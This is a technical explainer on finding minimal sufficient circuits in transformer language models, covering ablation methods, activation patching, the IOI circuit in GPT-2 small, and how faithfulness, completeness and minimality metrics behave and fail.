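# Searching for minimal sufficient sets of features behind a model behavior

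## Circuits, ablation and the search for a sufficient subset

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, defines the field as studying a neural network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Researchers usually pick one narrow behavior, such as completing a certain type of sentence correctly, and ask which parts of the trained network produce it. Most parts seem to matter little. Researchers call the subset they propose as responsible, including the connections within it, a *circuit*.

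To test a proposed circuit, researchers disable everything outside it and check whether the behavior survives. If it does, the circuit is a *sufficient* subset of the model's components. The goal of the search is to find a sufficient subset that is as small as possible.

### A transformer as a graph

Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network used in current language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. For each token position, it keeps a long list of numbers called the *residual stream*. The list starts as an encoding of the token, and each layer adds to these numbers. A layer has several attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another, and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately.

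Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that the heads in a layer work independently of one another and that each one simply adds its output to the stream. The final state is therefore a plain sum:

final state = token encoding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers

A last linear step turns this sum into logits. (The picture leaves out a rescaling operation called layer normalization.)

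The input to a head in the ninth layer is a sum with one term for each earlier head and MLP layer, so an experimenter can replace a single term and leave the rest alone. This makes it possible to draw the network as a graph. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) draw one arrow from a to f and another from b to f wherever some part of the network computes f(a + b). The heads and MLP layers are the nodes of this *computation graph*, and the arrows are its edges. A head's output stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it, so a head in the first layer has a direct edge to the last layer as well as to the second. A *component* is any node or edge that the search may keep or remove.

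The standard test model is GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP, so it has 144 heads in total. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, count its edges exactly. Each head reads from the residual stream three times, to compute a query, a key and a value. The query and key together determine which positions the head draws on, and the value determines what information it moves from them. Every earlier component therefore has three separate edges into the head. There are 66 ways to pick an earlier and a later layer, 144 pairs of heads for each, and three edges per pair, which makes 28,512 edges between heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) uses the same figure. Another 3,979 edges involve the MLP layers, the token encoding or the output, which brings the total to 32,491, or "about 32,000"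 in most papers.

A search either keeps or removes each component, so n components give 2ⁿ subsets. That is roughly 9 × 10⁴⁶ subsets for the 156 heads and MLP layers, and a number with 9,781 digits for the 32,491 edges. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) uses a larger graph, with a separate copy of every component at each token position. This gives GPT-2 small about 590,000 edges on short sentences and Llama-3-8B, a larger model from Meta, more than 25 million.

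### Scoring one behavior

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the running example in this field, *indirect object identification*, or IOI. The model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues generated test sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

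They scored the model mainly by *logit difference*, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 and ranked the correct name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The measure is deliberately narrow, so a component that raises both logits equally, perhaps because it detects that some name should come next, leaves the difference unchanged. The logit difference is also close to linear in the residual stream, so contributions from different components roughly add up. But it can rise merely because a patch damaged the model and lowered the wrong name's logit.

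The main alternative is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which compares two whole probability distributions over the next token. If P is the full model's distribution and Q that of the model with some components disabled, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · log( P(t) / Q(t) ),

summed over all tokens t. It is zero when the two agree exactly and positive otherwise. Suppose that the full model gives Mary a probability of 0.60, John 0.02 and all other tokens 0.38, and that the reduced model gives 0.30, 0.01 and 0.69, with the other tokens in their old proportions. Mary is 30 times as likely as John in both cases, so the logit difference is log 30, about 3.4, before and after. The KL divergence is about 0.20. Something changed, and only the second measure registers it.

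Practitioners disagree about which measure to prefer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend computing several and trust the logit difference most when they conflict. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, preferred KL divergence after trying to make a shrinking subgraph match the model's logit difference. In a single run, the subgraph's logit difference varied between 1.5 and 5.0, sometimes below the full model's and sometimes above it, so whether a component was dropped depended on when it was considered. However, KL divergence also tracks variation unrelated to the task.

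### Ablation and activation patching

To *ablate* a component is to run the model as usual but replace that component's activation, the numbers it outputs on the current input, with other values. Li and Janson compared several choices of replacement on IOI, ablating one head or MLP layer at a time and measuring how far the model's output moved from normal. They also proposed *optimal ablation*, which sets the component to whatever constant does the least damage. The last column of the table gives each result as a multiple of the one for optimal ablation.

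| Ablation | What replaces the activation | Damage for the median component, by Li and Janson's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 9.0 |
| Mean | The component's average over many inputs | 3.0 |
| Resampling | Its value on another input, drawn at random | 5.6 |
| Counterfactual | Its value on a matched input without the information that the task needs | 1.1 |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | 1.0 |

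Li and Janson's explanation for the ninefold difference between two ways of "removing" the same component is that an overwrite can delete information or insert false information. Suppose a classifier relies on one component to tell two inputs apart. If the overwrite deletes the component's information, the classifier should give each answer equal probability, and the KL divergence from the original answer is log 2, about 0.69. If the overwrite instead gives the component its value from the other input, the classifier is certain of the wrong answer, and the divergence is infinite. Zero ablation can mislead in a similar way, since later components may depend on an activation's usual average as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and used the mean. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the choice of ablation method may change the circuit that a search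 recovers for the same model and task.

In *activation patching*, the replacement comes from another run of the model. The method needs a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behavior, and a corrupted prompt, which differs in the detail under study. In this example, the clean prompt is the sentence above, and the corrupted one ends in "Mary gave a drink to", so the right answer becomes John. The numbers here are invented but realistic in size.

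1. Run the corrupted prompt and store all activations. The logits are 12.5 for Mary and 16.0 for John. Counting Mary minus John throughout, the logit difference is −3.5.
2. Run the clean prompt. Mary gets 16.0 and John 12.5, a difference of 3.5.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but overwrite the output of one attention head with its stored value. Everything after that head recomputes as normal. Mary now gets 14.5 and John 13.5, a difference of 1.0.

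The head's importance is the normal score minus the patched score, here 3.5 − 1.0 = 2.5. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the same definition. If overwriting another head lowered the score only to 3.4, that head would be a candidate for removal.

We can test a whole set, say three heads, by overwriting everything else. If the difference is 3.1, those three heads preserve most of the behavior by themselves, but if it is −2, the set is missing something essential.

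Patching can only reveal components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Both prompts above should be followed by a name, so a head that signals "a name comes next" has the same output in each, and swapping those outputs has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise making narrow changes to the prompt when exploring, and broad ones, such as replacing all the names, when confirming that a circuit is complete.

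### The circuit found by hand

Wang and colleagues used a finer version of this technique, *path patching*, which overwrites what one component passes to a chosen recipient and leaves its other connections unchanged. They worked backward from the logits, looking first for the heads that affected the logits directly, then for the heads that affected those heads, and so on. They found a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes.

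Three of the classes correspond to steps in solving the task. *Duplicate token heads* detect that a name has occurred before. *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) use this information to steer later heads away from the repeated name. *Name mover heads* copy the remaining name to the output. The other classes include heads that make the correct answer less likely and *backup name mover heads*, which take over the copying when the regular name mover heads are removed.

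With every head outside the 26-head circuit mean-ablated, the average logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56. Wang and colleagues reported this as a faithfulness of 87% of the model's performance. They left the MLP layers intact in these tests, and when they removed all the MLP layers after the first, the model could no longer do the task. The 26 heads are therefore sufficient only when the MLP layers are intact. Conmy and colleagues counted 1,041 edges in the circuit, about 3% of the graph.

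The IOI circuit dates from 2022, and GPT-2 small is tiny compared with the models people use today, but the task is still the usual test case. Chen and colleagues call it the most widely used task for circuit discovery, and *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, treats it as canonical. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) lists practical reasons for choosing it: the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and there is earlier work to compare against. The drawback is that methods may end up working well on IOI in particular. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, kept the task but added two others because nobody had studied them in this way.

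### Sufficient, necessary and small

A component is *necessary* if ablating it breaks the behavior, and a set of components is *sufficient* if the behavior survives when everything else is ablated. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a protein model, tests necessity by ablating one component at a time and sufficiency by ablating all but a chosen few.

The components that are individually necessary for a behavior may not be sufficient for it. Heimersheim and Nanda consider a component C that takes input from A and B. If C needs both inputs, ablating any one of the three components breaks the behavior, so a sweep over single components finds them all. If C needs only one input, ablating either A or B alone has no effect because the other still provides it, and the sweep finds only C. Yet C is not sufficient on its own, because it has no input when both A and B are ablated. The minimal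 sufficient sets are {A, C} and {B, C}. They are the same size, and necessity gives no reason to prefer either, since neither A nor B is individually necessary.

In a weaker sense also used in the literature, a set of activations is "sufficient" if patching it from the clean run into the corrupted one restores the behavior. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", in which an early head copies "Nobel" forward and a later neuron combines it with "Peace". Patching in the neuron's output is enough to restore "Prize", because that output already includes the head's contribution. But the model would fail if everything except the neuron were ablated. Restoring the behavior takes only a cross-section of the circuit, whereas preserving it when everything else is ablated takes the full chain. *MechRL* (2026), which trains a program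 to prune the graph of GPT-2 small, uses the stricter ablation test, as does most circuit search.

The whole network always passes even the strict test, which is one reason to look for small sets. People can examine 26 heads one by one and give each a role, but they can't do this with 32,000 edges. Wang and colleagues used their circuit to predict that, if it works by detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should disrupt it. When they added a sentence that repeated the other name, GPT-2 small rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the ordinary sentences. They conceded that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit.

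The other reason is intervention. Anyone who wants to change one behavior and leave the rest of the model alone would like to modify as few components as possible. Mueller and colleagues note that methods of this type sometimes give finer control over a model than standard training does. But a small set does not guarantee precision, because the same head may contribute to several behaviors.

How small a set can be depends on how much of the behavior it has to preserve. Heimersheim and Nanda would be more impressed by a set that recovers 80% of the performance with 1% of the components than by one that recovers 90% with 10%. There is some minimum size for any given level of performance, but they add that researchers typically test only that their set is sufficient and do not claim that it is the smallest.

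## Measuring whether a subset reproduces the behavior

Wang and colleagues called a circuit faithful if its average score was close to the full model's. Niels and Iván, two researchers in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, write this condition as |F(C) − F(M)| being small, where F is the task score, C the circuit and M the model. The trouble with a plain difference is that a gap of 0.46 could be a small or a large loss, depending on how much there was to lose. Much later work therefore uses a ratio. Mueller and colleagues define faithfulness as

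f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the task score, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. The denominator is the total amount of behavior that ablation removes, and the numerator is the part that the circuit preserves. A circuit with f = 0 does no better than the fully ablated network, and one with f = 1 has the same score as the full model.

In the patching example above, the full model's logit difference was 3.5. If every component takes its value from the corrupted prompt, the network behaves as it does on that prompt, and the difference is −3.5. A circuit that scores 3.1 then has

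f = (3.1 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 0.94.

Now suppose the replacement values are averages over sentences with unrelated names. The fully ablated network then favors neither Mary nor John, so m(∅) = 0, and the same score of 3.1 gives f = 3.1/3.5 = 0.89. Wang and colleagues calculated their figure of 87% as 3.10/3.56, which is equivalent to using a baseline of zero.

The value of f can fall below 0 or rise above 1. With the baseline of −3.5, a circuit that scores 4.2 has f = 1.1. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) explains that this can happen when the ablated components normally work against the correct answer. It reports that on a grammatical agreement task the median circuit was right on 77.7% of prompts and the original model on 76.4%. A circuit that scores −4.2 has f = −0.1, so its retained components push the model further toward the wrong answer than ablating everything does. *Data-driven Circuit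 Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) measured 59 circuits, each with 5% of the model's edges, that a fast gradient method had selected. Seventeen had a faithfulness below 0.3 and four were at or below zero, even on the type of data that the method had used to find them. *CircuitKIT* reports negative values without rounding them up to zero, because the sign is informative.

Whether a faithfulness score of 1.1 is better than 1 depends on the purpose. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers use "faithfulness" for two goals: finding the components that help with a task, and accounting for everything the model does on it, including what hurts performance. For the second goal, 1.1 is as far off as 0.9. Their benchmark has a separate summary measure for each goal, computed over many circuit sizes.

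A search for a small circuit also needs a faithfulness cutoff, and the choice of cutoff can change the result. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared IOI circuits in a normally trained model and a version trained adversarially, on inputs altered to cause errors. The adversarially trained version needed substantially fewer edges to reach 90% or 95% faithfulness, but the normally trained version's circuits were more faithful when averaged over all circuit sizes.

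### How the test procedure changes the score

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) examined how much these scores depend on the test, covering more variations than earlier work had. They reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation procedure. They then varied the procedure while keeping published circuits unchanged.

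Miller and colleagues' main case was the IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues had described as a set of edges but tested by ablating heads. In that test, every head in the circuit still passes its output to all later heads in the circuit, even along edges that the circuit excludes. When Miller and colleagues ablated those edges too, the average logit difference rose to almost 150% of the full model's, according to their LessWrong post of the same title. The circuit therefore matched the model much less closely when tested as a set of edges than when tested by ablating heads.

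A circuit may also specify the token position at which each component matters. Testing the circuit only at those positions raised the score on IOI but sharply lowered it on Docstring, a task in which a small attention-only model fills in the next argument name in a Python comment. Miller and colleagues took the drop to mean that the published Docstring circuit relies on a good deal of computation at positions its description leaves out.

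The kind of ablation changes the baseline as well as the circuit's score. One published circuit, in the model Pythia 2.8B, is for naming which of three sports a famous player plays. Mean-ablating every component leaves the model right about 33% of the time, which is chance. Resampling every component from a prompt about a player of another sport leaves it right 0% of the time, because the replacements carry a specific wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0% under resampling. Miller and colleagues say this does not refute the researchers who found the circuit, who aimed only to locate where the model recalls the fact.

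The term "mean ablation" still leaves open which prompts to average over and how many. Faithfulness on IOI rose steadily with the number of prompts in the average. Miller and colleagues suspect that averages over a few prompts are still biased toward particular wrong names, and that using many prompts cancels this out.

### Averaging before or after dividing

Suppose the baseline is zero and there are two prompts. The full model's logit differences are 6 and 1, and the circuit's are 5 and 2.

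- Averaging first gives 3.5/3.5, so f = 1.00.
- Dividing first gives 0.83 and 2.00, whose average is 1.42.

Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts before dividing. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher percentages for the same circuit when they divided for each prompt and then averaged the ratios. Both methods are still used. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) averages before dividing, and *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) averages the ratios of single prompts.

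Both averaging first and dividing first can mislead. In this example, averaging first gives a perfect score even though the circuit was wrong by a full point on both prompts, because the two errors cancel. Dividing first gives great weight to any prompt on which the full model barely distinguishes the two answers, and Miller and colleagues found single prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the IOI circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts, and they urged researchers to report the worst case too.

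Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that this variation is mostly harmless. They studied |1 − f| on single prompts, and also searched for a separate circuit for each prompt to rule out a poor fit to the average as the cause. On one prompt, the value was 0.27 with 31 edges and rose to around 80 when they allowed more edges. Such extremes usually occurred on prompts where the denominator was close to zero, and the undivided gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. This is a good answer to the concern about scores of 10,000%, but it does not remove the cancellation problem. Reporting the undivided gap for each prompt would be more informative than either average.

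### Accuracy, logit difference or the whole distribution

Accuracy changes only when an answer flips, so it can be identical for a circuit and the full model even when their logit differences are far apart. Suppose the full model always favors the correct name by a logit difference of 3.5, and the circuit always favors it by 0.5. Both have perfect accuracy, but measured by logit difference with a baseline of zero, the circuit has f = 0.14.

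Accuracy also depends on what counts as correct. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) compares the circuit's choice with the full model's choice rather than with the true answer. If the model gets a prompt wrong and the circuit gets it right, the circuit has failed to reproduce the model on that prompt.

With KL divergence from the full model as the score, m(N) is zero and the formula becomes f = 1 − KL(C)/KL(∅). KL divergence is never negative, so f cannot exceed 1, and any departure from the full model lowers f, including overshooting it. In practice, limited numerical precision can distort KL scores. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) recomputed the KL effect of ablating each edge of GPT-2 small on IOI. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, 19.3% of the edges had a negative score or an error above 10%. The affected scores were tiny, and the 1,000 highest-scoring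 edges were the same as in a more precise calculation. With bfloat16, a coarser format common in large models, only 85% of the top 1,000 matched.

### The ablation as part of the task

Miller and colleagues concluded that the edges a circuit needs depend on the ablation method, which is a stronger claim than that scores are noisy. They studied Tracr models, tiny transformers whose weights are compiled from a program, so the correct circuit is known in advance. One such model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. The circuit must include this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resampling, which replaces it with an identical copy.

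Conmy and colleagues tested three search algorithms on these models and found that none fully recovered the correct circuit. That circuit was the set of edges needed under zero ablation, but the algorithms used resampling, and two of them ablated nodes instead of edges. After Miller and colleagues matched the procedures, all three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly.

So a set of prompts alone does not determine a best circuit. For IOI, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, and mean ablation if it should cover only the choice between names. When a commenter objected that averages over ordinary web text would work as well as zeros for the first purpose, Miller and colleagues agreed that their wording had been imprecise. Mueller and colleagues adopted the general point in their benchmark and fixed a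 counterfactual prompt for every test item. This makes scores comparable, but it settles by convention which task the circuit performs.

### Zeroing 12 neurons and replacing them

Niels and Iván had noted in passing that a group of components with constant, nonzero output would look essential under zero ablation and irrelevant under resampling. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found such a group in a trained language model.

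Yavuz tested Qwen3-0.6B on ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". The score was the margin, which is the logit of the correct letter minus the logit of the other letter. Yavuz selected 12 neurons from two layers, six because zeroing them individually had the largest measured effect and six more using a gradient estimate. Yavuz intervened only at the last token of the prompt.

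| Intervention on the neurons | Reduction in the answer margin |
|---|---|
| Zero the 12 selected neurons | 27% |
| Zero 12 random neurons from the same layers | 0% |
| Replace the 12 with values from another question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| Replace the 12 with values from another question with the other correct letter | −1% |
| Replace the 12 with their average over other questions | 0% |

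The group of 12 neurons passed the usual checks, but a single neuron in layer 14 had the largest effect on all ten original questions, even after Yavuz swapped the two options. Yavuz zeroed all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons and found that their effects were additive, with no pair interacting beyond the preset threshold. The pattern of effects was almost unchanged on rephrased questions. On ten new questions, zeroing the same 12 neurons lowered the margin by 24%.

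The neurons' activations were nearly constant across questions. Their typical magnitude was 2.53, and they typically differed from their average over the other questions by only 0.12. Removing this steady signal damages the model's answer, but there is no evidence that the signal contains information about Paris or Stockholm.

Zeroing a neuron removes both its constant level and whatever varies with the question, and the random-neuron control cannot show which of the two caused the harm. The control tests only whether zeroing 12 random neurons in those layers would do as much harm. Since most neurons have little effect on the answer, almost any group chosen for its large effect will pass. Replacing the neurons' values with their values from other questions keeps the constant level and changes only the part that varies.

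The study is small, with ten questions for selection, ten for testing and one random group per question. It also ablates the group itself rather than everything outside it, so it tests necessity. The result still has a direct implication for sufficiency, because a search that uses zero ablation would tend to keep these neurons, while a search that uses resampling could drop them. In Yavuz's second study, on two-step questions, substituting values from other questions did disrupt the answer, so neurons selected in this general way are not always constant.

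Random controls have a related weakness at the level of whole heads and MLP layers. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five language models. For most tasks, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating a random set of the same size and composition. But ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. The difference was 0.7 percentage points of accuracy for circuits from one search method and 5.4 for those from another. The conclusions held with both zero and mean ablation.

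### When the worse circuit scores higher

A score that varies with the procedure could still be useful if it ranked circuits correctly. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it does.

Geng and colleagues started from 14 reference circuits. Four came from published analyses of trained language models: IOI, Docstring, Greater-Than (completing a span of years with a later year) and Acronym (predicting the letters of an acronym). The other ten came from InterpBench, a collection of small models, each built to contain a known circuit. For each reference circuit, they made alternatives of the same size by replacing some of its components, from a single one up to 75% of them, with components from outside the circuit.

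Each circuit received two scores. The first was ordinary faithfulness, measured as KL divergence on 100 prompts under resampling, mean or zero ablation. The second was how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 100 other prompts, always under resampling ablation. For Greater-Than, any later year counted as right. A pair of circuits was misranked if the one with the better faithfulness score agreed with the model less often. The table gives the share of altered-circuit pairs that were misranked for the four published tasks, with the average loss of agreement in those pairs in parentheses.

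| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% (2.8 points) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Docstring | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronym | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

On the Greater-Than task, choosing between two circuits by their faithfulness under zero ablation worked slightly worse than choosing at random. In one InterpBench model, 72% of the altered circuits scored higher than the known correct circuit under zero ablation, even though they agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often on average.

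Geng and colleagues then ran four automated search methods and compared pairs of equal-sized circuits found by the same method. On the four published tasks, faithfulness under resampling misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of the pairs, depending on the method. Overall, logit difference and probability difference misranked pairs about as often as KL divergence.

The automated methods' circuits were often close in quality, and under resampling the average loss in a misranked pair was only one or two points, or one or two prompts in a hundred. Some disagreement is unavoidable because KL divergence and answer agreement measure different things. The second score also uses resampling, which gives faithfulness under resampling an advantage over the other two. But neither near-ties nor the choice of metric explains losses of 25 points. The case against using zero ablation to choose between circuits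 is strong. Resampling is unreliable for this purpose when the candidates are close.

Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to what they call context distortion: ablation changes the input that a circuit's components receive from outside the circuit, so a circuit can score well because the replacement values happen to disrupt it little. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored the full model's own signals on some of the ablated connections. In 96 pairs, they found a set of connections that made the better circuit score higher when restored, both on the prompts used to find the set and on new ones. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections they had defined was enough. They allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, and the restored signals may contain information that neither circuit could compute. The experiment therefore supports their explanation but does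 not provide a better way to score circuits.

### The right output by another route

A high faithfulness score means that a set of components is sufficient for one measure of the behavior, on the prompts tested, when everything else is replaced in one particular way. Exact methods can sometimes certify the result for a whole range of inputs. Even then, the score measures only outputs, and Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without containing the mechanism the model uses.

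One reason is that interventions put the network into unusual states. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes that patching tests do this by design. In such a state, a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs may produce the right answer. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), earlier work showed that this can happen when researchers patch only part of an activation, though others have disputed how common it is. The paper creates test cases in which researchers know which interventions succeed through the wrong pathway, by adding pathways that don't affect a trained model's normal operation.

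Causal scrubbing is a stricter test than mean ablation. It starts from an explanation of what each component does and replaces activations with others that the explanation treats as equivalent. For example, if a neuron is supposed to exceed some value only when a variable contains text, replacing its activation with any other typical value above that threshold should change nothing. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained with most of their weights at zero to make their circuits easy to read. Those circuits passed a test with mean ablation but did not fully meet the standard of causal scrubbing.

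## Completeness and the different meanings of minimal

A circuit can be faithful and still leave out part of what the model uses. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical but separate circuits, C₁ and C₂, either of which can do the task alone. C₁ is perfectly faithful, because the model can still do the task when everything else is ablated, but an explanation that covers only C₁ leaves out C₂, which is half of the mechanism.

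A faithful circuit can also contain irrelevant components. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) points out the extreme case, the full model, which is both necessary and sufficient for every behavior it shows but is not minimal for many of them. Wang and colleagues therefore supplemented faithfulness with *completeness*, which detects missing components, and *minimality*, which detects irrelevant ones.

### Completeness

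Let F(C) be the average logit difference when only the components in C are intact. Write C∖K for the circuit without the components in K, and M∖K for the full model without them. A circuit C is complete if

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every subset K of C.

Ablating the same set of components K in the circuit and in the full model should leave the two with similar scores. Wang and colleagues call the difference between these scores the *incompleteness score*. In their example, if K is all of C₁, the circuit C₁ has nothing left and fails, while the model still has C₂ and succeeds. C₁ is therefore incomplete, but C₁ and C₂ together meet the criterion. For the same reason, a complete circuit has to include backup components. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) instead defines completeness by the damage from removing the circuit. It reaches a similar conclusion, that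 the circuit must contain both of two inputs if either is enough.

The IOI circuit has 26 heads, so there are 2²⁶, or about 67 million, choices of K. Wang and colleagues sampled them in three ways:

- They drew ten subsets at random.
- They removed one whole class of heads at a time, such as all the name mover heads.
- They built up K greedily. At each step, they drew ten of the circuit's remaining heads at random and added one of them to K.

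The stated aim of the greedy search was to maximize the incompleteness score. But the published pseudocode picks the head whose removal most changes the circuit's own score, which is a related but different quantity.

Random subsets and whole classes gave low incompleteness scores, but the greedy search found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the full model's logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from different classes. One combined two name mover heads with three heads that help to detect the repeated name. Wang and colleagues could not tell from these subsets what the circuit was missing. The IOI circuit fails the completeness criterion despite the low scores elsewhere, because the criterion must hold for every K.

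They also tested a "naive" circuit that leaves out the backup heads and several others. It has 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit, and its score was within 0.1 of the model's, while the full circuit's score was 0.46 away. The naive circuit is therefore both smaller and more faithful, but it is incomplete. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads from both the model and the circuit was enough to show this, because the model kept working where the naive circuit failed. Under the greedy search, however, the two circuits had similarly high incompleteness scores.

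Many later papers use "completeness" for a much narrower test, in which K is the entire circuit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* defines it as

(m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

which is the share of the behavior that remains after ablating the circuit. A perfect circuit scores 0. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses a scale that runs the other way: it gives a completeness of 0.998 to circuits whose removal leaves the model right on only 0.44% of prompts.

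The narrow test needs only one choice of K, but it can be too easy to pass. *Query Circuits* (2025) compared several search methods and found that the model scored uniformly low without their circuits, even though the circuits differed in faithfulness. If a task requires two components, a circuit that contains only one of them still passes.

### Minimality

Wang and colleagues' other criterion requires that for every component v in C, there is some subset K of the remaining components for which

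|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

In words, each component must make a difference, either in the full circuit or after some other components are removed. The two-circuit example shows why K is needed. Removing one component of C₁ from the combined circuit has no effect, because C₂ still does the task. If we first remove K = C₂, removing the same component destroys the behavior, so the component counts as relevant.

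This is easier to establish than completeness, because a single suitable K per component is enough. For most heads, Wang and colleagues used the other members of the head's class. When they removed any three of the four S-inhibition heads, the circuit scored between 0.43 and 1.01, and removing the fourth lowered the score to 0.24. Some heads had much weaker effects. Removing one backup head lowered the score from 0.45 to 0.41, a change of about 1% of the full model's logit difference, which they accepted as nontrivial. Because the criterion uses the absolute value of the change, a component can also pass if it lowers the score. With two of the three name mover heads removed, removing the third raised the score from 1.91 to 2.11.

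A fixed cutoff for a "large" effect works badly when the effect is spread across many heads. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters learn invented labels for sentences from examples in the prompt. About twenty heads write the class of each example sentence into the position of its label. No single head accounts for more than 5% of the effect, and ablating six of them had no more impact than ablating six random heads from the same layers. But the top twenty together account for 64–92% of the effect. Removing these heads one at a time could therefore make each of them seem irrelevant.

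### Two components that cancel

Niels and Iván showed that a set can pass all three of Wang and colleagues' tests and still contain components that do nothing useful. In their example, node A does the task perfectly. Two other nodes always output +1 and −1, and a final node adds all three outputs. The constants cancel when both are present, but ablating either one sets it to zero, and the remaining constant makes the answer completely wrong.

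| Components left intact | Score | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, +1, −1 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A, +1 | 0 | No | No | Yes |
| A | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The set {A, +1, −1} is the full model, so it is faithful and complete by definition. It is also minimal, because removing any one node lowers the score from 1 to 0. But {A} passes the same tests with a third of the nodes. If noise in the constants hurt performance slightly, {A} would do the task better than the full model.

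The result in the middle row is stranger. The set {A, +1} counts as minimal because removing +1 has a large effect, even though the effect is to repair the circuit. The set also counts as incomplete, and removing +1 makes it complete. Niels and Iván object that people normally take "incomplete" to mean that something is missing. They trace the problem to the case where K is empty. The completeness condition is then the same as the faithfulness condition, so any unfaithful circuit is also incomplete.

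Whether a set is minimal also depends on how a researcher divides the network into nodes. Niels and Iván merge +1 and −1 into a single node O, which always outputs zero. The computation is the same, but {A, O} is not minimal, because removing O never changes anything. Splitting O back into two nodes makes the full set minimal again. The finer division hides removable parts, although one would expect it to expose more of them.

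They also divide the network another way, with a new node Σ that adds +1 and −1 before passing the result on. They argue that the full set is no longer minimal, since removing Σ alone has no effect. That is true if K is empty, but Wang and colleagues' formula allows any K. If K contains +1, the circuit is wrong because Σ passes on −1, and removing Σ makes it right. Σ therefore meets the formula's condition, and so does the full set.

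Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, note that simplicity is hard to measure by counting entities, because it is often unclear what counts as one and a complex entity adds no more to the count than a simple one. The IOI circuit, for instance, can be counted as 26 heads or 1,041 edges. A circuit is therefore minimal only relative to a particular computation graph.

### Four grades of minimality

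Niels and Iván concluded that a minimality test should cover groups of components as well as single ones. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, make that distinction explicit. They start from any yes-or-no test of faithfulness, such as a KL divergence below a cutoff, and define four grades. A faithful circuit is

- *quasi-minimal* if it contains at least one component whose removal makes it unfaithful;
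- *locally minimal* if removing any single component makes it unfaithful;
- *subset-minimal* if none of its proper subsets is faithful;
- *smallest*, or cardinally minimal, if no faithful circuit in the whole model has fewer components.

As long as the empty circuit is unfaithful, a circuit that meets one of these definitions also meets every definition above it in the list. Meeting the stricter definitions generally takes more computation.

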